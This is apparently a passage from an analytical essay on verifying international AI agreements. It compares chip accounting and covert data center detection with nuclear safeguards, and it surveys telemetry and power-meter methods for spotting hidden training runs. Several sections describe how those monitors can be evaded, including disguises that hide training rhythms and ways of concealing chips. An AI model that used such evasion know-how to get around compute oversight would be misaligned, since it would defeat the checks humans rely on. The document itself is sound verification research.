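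Monthly balances help, since 1 percent of a month's plutonium is less than 7 kilograms. But a thief could take a little each month, and a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error. The IAEA therefore also monitors the plant's operations.

Nuclear accounting can detect missing material but take months to do so. In 2005, operators of the Thorp reprocessing plant in England followed up a discrepancy in their material accounts and found a broken pipe that had been leaking dissolved fuel into a sealed cell for about eight months. The leaked fuel contained about 160 kilograms of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, none of which had left the building.

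### A margin of error for chips

A chip is a discrete object with a serial number, so two careful inspectors who count the chips in the same data hall should get the same number. That makes chips more like reactor fuel assemblies, which the IAEA counts individually, than like plutonium in a tank.

Sampling is also effective when many items are missing. Suppose a company declares 100,000 servers but has secretly removed 1,000 of them. By the IAEA's sampling formula, an inspector who picks 230 servers from the list at random has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. A thief who needs only four containers of plutonium would leave far fewer missing items for an inspector to find.

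Unlike plutonium, chips could report their own location. Each chip would use a secret cryptographic key to prove its identity to a remote verifier, which could estimate where the chip was without an inspector visiting. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so the method depends on how well the hardware protects the key.

All these checks apply to declared chips, but errors in a worldwide count come mostly from missing or false records. Although no one has shown that such a count could be accurate to 1 percent, assuming the same percentage for chips and plutonium makes them easier to compare.

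| | Large reprocessing plant | World's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 tonnes of plutonium a year | About 20 million H100-equivalents |
| One percent | 80 kilograms | 200,000 H100-equivalents |
| Main sources of error | Measurements; residue in pipes | Missing or false records |
| What the remainder could do | Supply about ten bombs | Repeat one of the largest training runs of 2024 in about five and a half days |
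| How long it stays useful | Thousands of years | Roughly four years for leading models |

In February 2025 the largest AI data center in the world had the computing power of 200,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Running at 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days, that many chips could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 18 times the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported for training the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the leading models of 2024. A state that had to scatter the chips would get less computing from them, but a 1 percent remainder could still support a serious AI program, just as 80 kilograms of plutonium could support a serious weapons program.

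The hidden chips would lose their value much faster, however. AI developers have used each generation of chips to train leading models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress. The world's total computing power is growing by a factor of about 2.6 a year. If that continued for three years, a hidden stock that began as 1 percent of the total would end up as less than 0.06 percent. This falling share would hurt a state that wanted to keep up with its rivals, but it would matter much less to one that needed only a fixed amount of computing. The share would not fall if an agreement stopped everyone else from adding chips.

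### Who owns the chips

The best public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI starts from chip companies' earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports, then assigns the chips to buyers. In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten used in mid-2026, it had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners.

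Most of those 3.36 million H100-equivalents are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's "other" category includes smaller cloud companies, national laboratories, and businesses that run their own servers. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, and at that rate CoreWeave alone could account for a quarter of the category. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is still about 5 percent of the total, or five times the remainder in the table.

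Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An agreement with these five American companies would quickly cover most of the chips, but few of China's.

Monitors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is or who is using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, which Epoch AI counts under the cloud companies that supply it. Chip companies also usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker rather than the final user. Smugglers can divert chips after that delivery, and the sales figures will still include them.

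More is now known about where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it had mapped an estimated 44 percent, at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Estimates it added in October, based on customs records, suggest that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself.

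AI chips are also harder to count because the stock is growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, an inspector who took a full inventory once a year, as nuclear inspectors do at many sites, would find each time that most of the stock was new.

### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling gives the best evidence of how well outsiders can track chips when some buyers want to hide them. The accounting for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembles a nuclear material balance. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at its sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports. Nobody has proved that these chips went to China.

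American prosecutors have also accused several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifies that $510 million worth arrived there. One smaller order, of about 2,400 chips, was still large enough that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on court papers and news reports, nevertheless lists it as a successful diversion.

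The public cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that it lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second calculation, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, gives a similar total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower estimate of about 452,000, but its range overlaps with Epoch AI's.

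So outsiders know that large-scale smuggling happened, and roughly how large it was, but not where most of the chips are. The smuggling case probably makes detection look easier than it would be against a covert program. Selling the chips is legal inside China and sellers have to attract customers, so reporters could find dozens of sellers on online marketplaces. A government buying for a secret project would not need to advertise. On the other hand, the smugglers faced only ordinary export enforcement, which is much weaker than a treaty requiring every owner to account for every chip.

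Small purchases can also appear in public records. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the American research group C4ADS reports finding at least 56 restricted American-designed chips in the contracts of Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months. Many were part of large orders for other equipment. Fifty-six chips would equip seven of the eight-chip clusters that Scher considers effectively undetectable, but they would be too few for a large training run.

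### China's chips and rented computing

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 how much computing power Chinese companies could use.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
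| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the range for the total is 3 million wide, so a hidden cluster of 200,000 would be far too small to detect this way. Outsiders relying on public sources can achieve roughly this accuracy without China's cooperation, though intelligence agencies may do better.

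Chinese-made chips are currently easy to count. ChinaTalk is more confident in its estimate of these chips than in its estimates of smuggled or rented ones, because Chinese chip companies publish sales figures and some have prepared to list their shares. However, the Chinese government could tell them to stop publishing.

China's output of AI chips is also small. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.9 million for the United States. If one B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, Huawei's output equals 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. Secretly setting aside a tenth of that output would yield the equivalent of at most about 40,000 H100s. For now, a large hidden stock would have to include many foreign chips, which foreign suppliers have records of.

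Renting AI chips has no nuclear counterpart, since a state cannot build a bomb with uranium that stays in another country. ChinaTalk's largest category consists of chips, many of them in Southeast Asia, that Chinese companies use over the internet. These chips never cross China's border, so customs records do not show who uses them. ChinaTalk wanted cloud companies to be required to identify their customers.

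A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, data center operators will presumably have to identify their large customers, which would create new records. Customers could still deceive them by using front companies. And if the rule drives Chinese developers back to smuggled or domestic chips, the United States may end up knowing less about the chips they have.

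### How much China could hide

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing power China could hide from a determined search. It assumes that the United States and China make the deal described in *AI 2040: Plan A*, that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, and that China starts competently diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure falls in that range.

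Discussions of the estimate include several absolute numbers that seem to conflict. In the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post, a reader cites a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while the covert project in the scenario's storyline has about 500,000. Much of the confusion comes from the size of the world total, which the scenario projects will be about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times the stock in Epoch AI's count. The table converts each figure using the scenario's total.

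| Amount hidden (H100-equivalents) | Share of 200 million | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1 to 1.4% | The 80 percent range |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | The covert project in the storyline |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | The median estimate |
| 3 million | 1.5% | The share that a search would miss, as Astral Codex Ten reports it |

On this basis, the first three figures are consistent. The 1.5 percent figure is just above the range, so it may be a rounded worst case.

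The readers also disagreed about whether the median of 1.5 million chips already allows for detection. The post's author replied that it does not, but the estimate covers only chips that China could acquire without unambiguous evidence reaching the United States. These statements can both be true if the estimate accounts for detection of the diversion itself but not for the chance that spies, auditors or insiders expose the project later. In that case, China might start with 1.5 million chips, but exposure would later end some of these projects.

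Much depends on the assumption of competent American policy. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had already brought about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. Most of those chips are presumably in ordinary commercial use, and a treaty search might find them. But China has never officially imported them, so it could leave some out of its declaration without contradicting its own customs records. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

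The opening declaration would probably be the weakest point of any such deal. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement began. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa, where they had to reconstruct years of past production. Old chips, at least, wear out and fall behind newer ones.

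The usefulness of a hidden stock of chips depends on how much AI progress relies on computing power. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would take 6 times as long for a project with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship held at much smaller scales, a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would take about 26 times as long as one with all of it, or 10 to 44 times across that range. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project calculated the smaller project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

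## What hidden data centers and enrichment plants look like from outside

Any chips a state keeps out of a count still have to run somewhere. How much the building stands out depends mostly on how many chips it holds. 100,000 H100s need a site that is conspicuous in satellite images, while 100 fit in a shipping container. Nuclear facilities vary just as much. A plutonium reactor is very hard to hide, but a centrifuge plant can pass for an ordinary industrial building.

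### Floor area, power and heat

The table compares AI sites of four sizes with three kinds of weapons plant. The nuclear rows describe plants that make enough material for one bomb a year.

| Site | Floor area | Electricity | Waste heat | What shows outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 30 m² | 0.1 MW | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 200 to 300 m² | 1 MW | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's or hotel's |
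| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 2,000 m² | 10 MW | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 20,000 to 100,000 m² | 100 to 150 MW | 100 to 150 MW | Rows of cooling units and generators; a substation |
| Centrifuge plant | About 1,000 m² | 0.03 MW | 0.03 MW | Little that is distinctive |
| Plutonium reactor | About 2,000 m² | Minor | 25 MW | A specialized building; heat once it runs |
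| Small chemical plant | One three-story building | No standard figure | No standard figure | Smells and chemical residue |

Most of the AI figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten, at their rate of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the power and heat columns match. The floor area for 1,000 H100-equivalents is interpolated between the next smaller and next larger sites. For 100,000, the smaller area is scaled up from the 10,000 site, and the larger is the announced footprint of a 100 MW data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, a case study in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The upper power figure comes from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which estimates that 100,000 H100s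 need about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and networking. Google's data center in Omaha falls within this range. According to Epoch AI, it has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of capacity for its computers, or about 119 MW per 100,000 H100s.

The table's figures for the nuclear plants are a tenth of the National Research Council's estimates for making ten significant quantities a year. The centrifuge plant would hold about 1,000 machines. A state whose centrifuges did only a fifth as much work as the council assumed would need about 5,000 machines and five times the space. The reactor's floor area is that of the main building at al-Kibar, which was about 47 meters on each side. Chemical weapons plants have no similar benchmark, so the last row describes Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant.

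By these measures, a centrifuge plant is much less conspicuous than a large data center. It uses less electricity than the container with 100 H100s and spreads it over a much larger floor, so it draws only about 30 watts per square meter. The 10 MW data center draws about 5,000, which is why it needs so much cooling equipment. Satellites could easily find the older gaseous diffusion plants that several nuclear powers built before centrifuges took over, because those plants were enormous and used a great deal of electricity.

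A 25 MW plutonium reactor gives off about as much heat as 25,000 H100s, so it is closer to a large AI site than an enrichment plant is. The National Research Council considered it "practically impossible" to hide plutonium production, partly because infrared sensors on satellites would detect the waste heat. But it was considering a reactor ten times as powerful, and no reactor gives off this heat until it starts up. Syria's Al-Kibar reactor never started up, so heat played no part in its discovery.

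A nuclear plant's capacity can naturally be measured against one bomb a year, but AI has no equivalent benchmark. A rough substitute is the training run of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could repeat that run in 11 days, and 10,000 could in about 110. A site with 1,000 would need three years, and the container with 100 would need thirty. So a site small enough to look ordinary is too slow to train even a leading 2024 model by itself, though it could do research, run a finished model, or contribute to a larger run split across many sites.

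### Where a search breaks down

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size an international agreement would become unenforceable. They start from the principle that inspectors must control any concentration of computing power large enough to break the agreement. This gives inspectors three tasks: stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to those sites, and find existing chips held elsewhere. In eight proposals for international agreements, they identify fifteen kinds of measure for policing monitored sites, eleven for controlling new chips, and only eight for finding hidden chips.

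At monitored sites, inspectors can watch each chip individually with cameras, power measurements and checks on the work it does. If doubts remain, they can have the power cut off. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track all of them, or halt production as a last resort. Monitoring sites and tracking new chips both become more expensive as a violation takes fewer chips, because more owners could break the rules, but neither suddenly fails below a certain number.

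Below a certain size, a site holding hidden chips can no longer be found. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more buildings it could be. It also employs fewer people and leaves fewer permits, sales records and news reports. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that as sites shrink, the search for hidden chips will become impossible before other tasks do.

The ranking covers only technical feasibility, which makes the other two tasks look easier than they would be in practice. A worldwide halt to chip production would be technically simple, but governments seem unlikely to agree to one over a few doubtful sites. Still, of the three tasks, smaller projects most directly undermine the search for hidden chips.

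Koopmanschap and Barten find that data centers nobody is trying to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, and are much harder to detect below that. They cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden data center of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape notice, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They rate satellites, aircraft and power records as only partly effective at detecting a hidden data center of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

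Several proposed agreements would have to police sites much smaller than these. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban computing clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s at peak speed, and would require a license above 10^17, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s. Satellites can probably find a site large enough to be banned if nobody is hiding it, but the licensing and monitoring rules also cover sites that look like any other building.

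### The evidence for the 10 MW line

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is based partly on the Data Center Classifier, a 2025 project by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

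Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. A classifier that finds half of such sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range, which includes Scher and Thiergart's example of 5,000 H100s drawing 6 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten support the figure with a separate argument about cooling. Cooling towers, which release heat into the air by evaporating water, make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings, so a row of tall cooling towers beside a 2,000 m² building is a reason to look more closely.

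But the United States has almost six million commercial buildings, so 3 percent of the smaller ones is still more than 150,000. Most of their cooling towers are small rooftop units, which an analyst would have to distinguish from a data center's equipment by size and shape. At 1 MW, cooling towers are no longer a useful clue, because a data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a supermarket or an office block. A 0.1 MW data center needs only packaged air conditioners, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

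Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single open study. The study shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not how small a site a more determined search could find. They also warn that their range for hidden sites is very uncertain because so little research has examined such sites.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures large sites

Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers, the largest public one, shows what a small group can learn without secret sources or permission to enter. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, and seldom starts with a satellite image. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. It then searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because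 they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI sometimes finds one site while looking for another. Its search for a Meta data center in Ohio also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory in these images: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Local permits add details that images can't show. For example, American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, the owner, and site plans.

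Epoch AI then estimates power from the cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies about 212 MW. Few estimates are this close. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's power supply for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. It once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size. It then estimates the number of chips from the power, using what it knows of the chips each company owned at the time.

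In early December 2026 the survey covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computers. The largest by power was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW. The largest by computing power was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and a capacity of 946 MW. Both are about a hundred times the size below which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection starts to fail.

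Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, but the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is not hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power.

The survey is weaker evidence about covert sites than its coverage suggests. Most of its entries are in the United States, where companies advertise their projects and local governments publish permits. A government hiding a site would not release this information. Even some large sites that nobody is hiding lack obvious cooling fans, the most useful clue. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building has none, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space.

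### Watching a known site and finding an unknown one

Satellite images are much more useful for checking an owner's claims about a known site than for finding an unknown one. In April 2025 the builder of the Ajman data center announced that its steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image from earlier that month. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Images taken during construction can also show details that a roof later covers, such as the foundations of the halls, which analysts might use to estimate how many rows of equipment will fit.

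Outsiders have a long time to notice a large site while it is being built. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from planning to operation at 18 to 30 months. At Google's Omaha site, land clearing was visible in November 2021, more than two years before the first building opened. If analysts recognize the site early, they can raise questions before any chips arrive.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may be too generic and their layouts vary between companies and countries. A warehouse can have the same footprint, though loading bays around its edges may distinguish it. Smaller data centers often occupy existing offices or industrial buildings, so there may be no construction to see. Software that searches whole countries for data centers is still mostly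 an idea, according to the Federation.

This is compatible with Clymer's perfect score above 10 MW because the two tasks are different. Hidden sites are so rare that a program can do well on a set of selected images and still produce an unmanageable list of false leads when it searches a country.

Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites and photograph buildings from the side. The company behind the Colossus data center in Memphis, an older neighbor of Colossus 2, had applied for permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 there by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. However, a foreign government would rarely allow such a flight over a secret site, and a sharper picture would not reveal what is inside an ordinary-looking building.

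### Heat, exhaust and electricity records

Thermal images can show whether a building is in use, which ordinary photographs often can't. Freely available thermal images are usually too coarse to separate one building from its neighbors. Those from the American Landsat satellites, for example, have pixels about 100 meters across. Commercial images are now much sharper. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published one with a resolution of 3.5 meters that showed active cooling systems and substations at a large data center in Rockdale, Texas. The image is good evidence that satellites can detect a large computing site at work, but this data center mines bitcoin, so heat alone doesn't identify AI.

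Some data centers also produce air pollution that can be detected from space. Colossus 2 gets electricity from its own gas turbines, which release nitrogen oxides. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) measured this pollution with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the contiguous United States every hour. Each of its pixels covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, far too large to show a building, so the researchers averaged two weeks of images at a time, rotated them to align the wind direction, and subtracted the pollution Memphis had produced before the turbines arrived. They calibrated the results against seven power plants that measure their own emissions.

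Researchers using satellite data first detected a plume from the site in December 2025, soon after the turbines began running. From March to August 2026, emissions averaged about 870 kilograms an hour, roughly 19 times the 47 kilograms they expected under the permit for the site's permanent turbines. Their method would not have detected emissions at that lower rate. The satellite detected a power plant running mostly without the required pollution controls, and the researchers already knew where to look. The method could help confirm that a suspected site is operating, but it is unlikely to find one that burns gas cleanly or takes its power from the grid.

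Electricity records can also help identify data centers, if the utility shares them. Data centers draw roughly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less when they are empty. A 10 MW site would be noticeable in these records, but many ordinary customers look similar. Koopmanschap and Barten list metal smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories, hospitals and university campuses. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

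Nobody knows exactly how many ordinary data centers there are. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about 500 above 10 MW, taken from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that gives a range of 335 to 1,325. Pilz and Heim thought these figures were probably too low because they left out many Chinese sites and data centers that companies run for themselves. They put the number above 0.1 MW at between 10,000 and 30,000. An AI site of around 0.1 MW also resembles millions of other commercial electricity customers, such as large shops with refrigerators.

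Koopmanschap and Barten suggest comparing power records with images, since a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of electricity. They treat the two as independent, but most large, steady users of electricity also need large cooling systems, so a paper mill or bitcoin mine could look suspicious in both. The comparison would therefore shorten the list of suspects by less than independent evidence would. It also requires utilities to cooperate, which a government running a covert program would not allow.

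### What intelligence agencies might add

All of this comes from public research, and governments may be able to do better. In 2019 President Trump published an American image of an Iranian launch pad that was sharper than anything commercial satellites could then provide. Agencies can also intercept communications and use electronic and seismic sensors, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect these to help only modestly against a careful opponent. The heaviest data traffic in a training run stays inside the data center. Seismic sensors can pick up underground activity only from nearby, so they can help check a suspected location but not find one. Teague and colleagues studied one unusual location for data centers and concluded that states were comparatively unlikely to use it, though the risk was not zero.

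Agencies also rarely depend on images alone. A shipment or a source can lead them to a few likely buildings, which are much easier to examine by satellite than a whole country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite, aerial and infrared images as most useful alongside inspections of suspect sites. The nuclear record supports this approach, since analysts needed photographs from inside the reactor at al-Kibar to identify it. Satellite images would show more at a covert AI site of 10,000 H100-equivalents than at a one-bomb centrifuge plant, as long as other evidence had led analysts to the site.

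## Forbidden training inside known data centers

A state with large commercial data centers may not need a hidden one to train a forbidden model, because the same chips can do many different jobs. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which can then run copies of it, as the research group Forethought points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Dario Amodei has put the number of copies in the millions.

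The owner of a site like Colossus 2 could also assign a tenth of its chips to a secret project, enough to repeat the largest Llama 3.1 training run in about ten days. The building would look the same from outside and use about as much electricity as before. Without readings that outsiders can trust, powerful chips "can be silently repurposed", according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

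Enrichment plants pose a similar problem, because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. But inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched by holding a detector against a pipe or cylinder, because uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy. They can also find evidence of enrichment in stray particles. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors at Fordow noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. Samples from the plant were then found to contain particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared only 60 percent. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation.

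A chemical plant can also switch products, though it may leave residue for inspectors to sample. Inspectors who obtained a trained AI model could guess from its size and abilities how much computing went into it, but no instrument could measure this directly, so they would do better to catch the training while it is happening.

### How training differs from inference

In training, chips repeatedly run examples through the model (the forward pass), work out how each of the model's numbers should change (the backward pass), and then change them (the update). Inference needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update is the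 most recognizable part of training because it briefly lowers the chip's power use.

Chips that train one model together also have to stay synchronized. They calculate separately, then exchange results before starting the next step. They use more power while calculating than while communicating, so the whole group's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips serving customers have no shared rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and the mix of work keeps changing.

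The exchanges create heavy traffic between racks of chips, whereas a single rack can often serve customers by itself. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* therefore considers whether governments could slow training by unplugging the cables between racks or limiting how much data they carry.

### Measuring individual chips

AI chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second from nine Nvidia chip models, over 1,404 runs of 162 jobs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then disguised training and improved the software over five rounds. On the hardest disguised cases, of kinds new to the software, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

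These hard cases ran on single chips. The software caught at least 99.6 percent of the training that used several chips, which is encouraging because a large forbidden run would need thousands. But the largest of these tests used only eight chips, and the software also flagged about 3 percent of jobs that were not training. A chip's owner also controls the software that reports the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would need tamper-proof hardware to work against an owner.

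An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. They tested four disguises, each against a detector that had not been exposed to it. The detector caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

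In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector that learns only from recordings of permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of short recordings of training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate were typical, probes on 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to wait until many chips triggered alarms together. They would also have to supervise the initial recording of permitted work, because Kimpson found that a corrupted recording can make the detector miss training without any sign that it has failed.

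### One meter for a whole data center

A single meter on a data center's power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this idea on simulated data, because companies don't share measurements from real sites. The simulated data center devotes nine-tenths of its AI power to one main job, either training or inference, and the rest to eight smaller training jobs. When the main job is training, its power use drops by about 30 percent each time the chips communicate.

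The meter records only the site's total power, at least twice a second. Software then looks for a regular rise and fall in that power. The frequency drifts because every training step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or develop faults. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96 percent of five-minute stretches of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent when the frequency was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted substantially.

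The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at 46 settings in all. The method still detected at least 95 percent of the five-minute stretches at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise they found, a variant of one of the eight, hid 73 percent of the stretches.

Large training runs last for weeks or months, so the researchers also combined a full day of evidence. They set the alarm so that an honest site would have about a 0.1 percent chance of ever triggering it, and it went off three times in 2,000 simulated honest days. When training runs used the best disguise, the alarm caught 87 percent of them within a day. More time would not have helped much, because in nearly all the runs it missed, the evidence was not building up.

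With a false-alarm rate this low, inspectors would wrongly flag about one site instead of ten in the earlier example of 1,000 data centers.

In a trial with a small language model, the best disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result, so a run that would normally last 100 days would take 193 on the same chips. That is much more than the 30 percent increase that Scher and Thiergart thought would hardly deter a cheating government, though a state with plenty of chips might still accept it.

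These results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data center, and nobody has yet checked that with an outside meter. The researchers based their simulation of training on published measurements but had to devise the one for inference themselves. The meter detects training by its rhythm, but some permitted work, such as large batches of inference, has the same rhythm. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the meter would detect them but would not reliably show how large each one was.

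### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, proposes six largely independent layers of checking for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Baker also wrote the nuclear verification study cited earlier and worked on the power study.

| Layer | What it would do | State of development | Possible without the host's consent? |
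|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep records of what each chip does | Basic versions are common; versions secure against a state are not ready | No |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Pilot projects | No |
| Physical sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for the power used | Laboratory tests and simulations | No |
| Whistleblower programs | Encourage and protect staff who report violations | Could start soon | Hardly |
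| Staff interviews | Let inspectors question employees | Could start soon | No |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already exists | Yes |

Baker and his co-authors think that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors.

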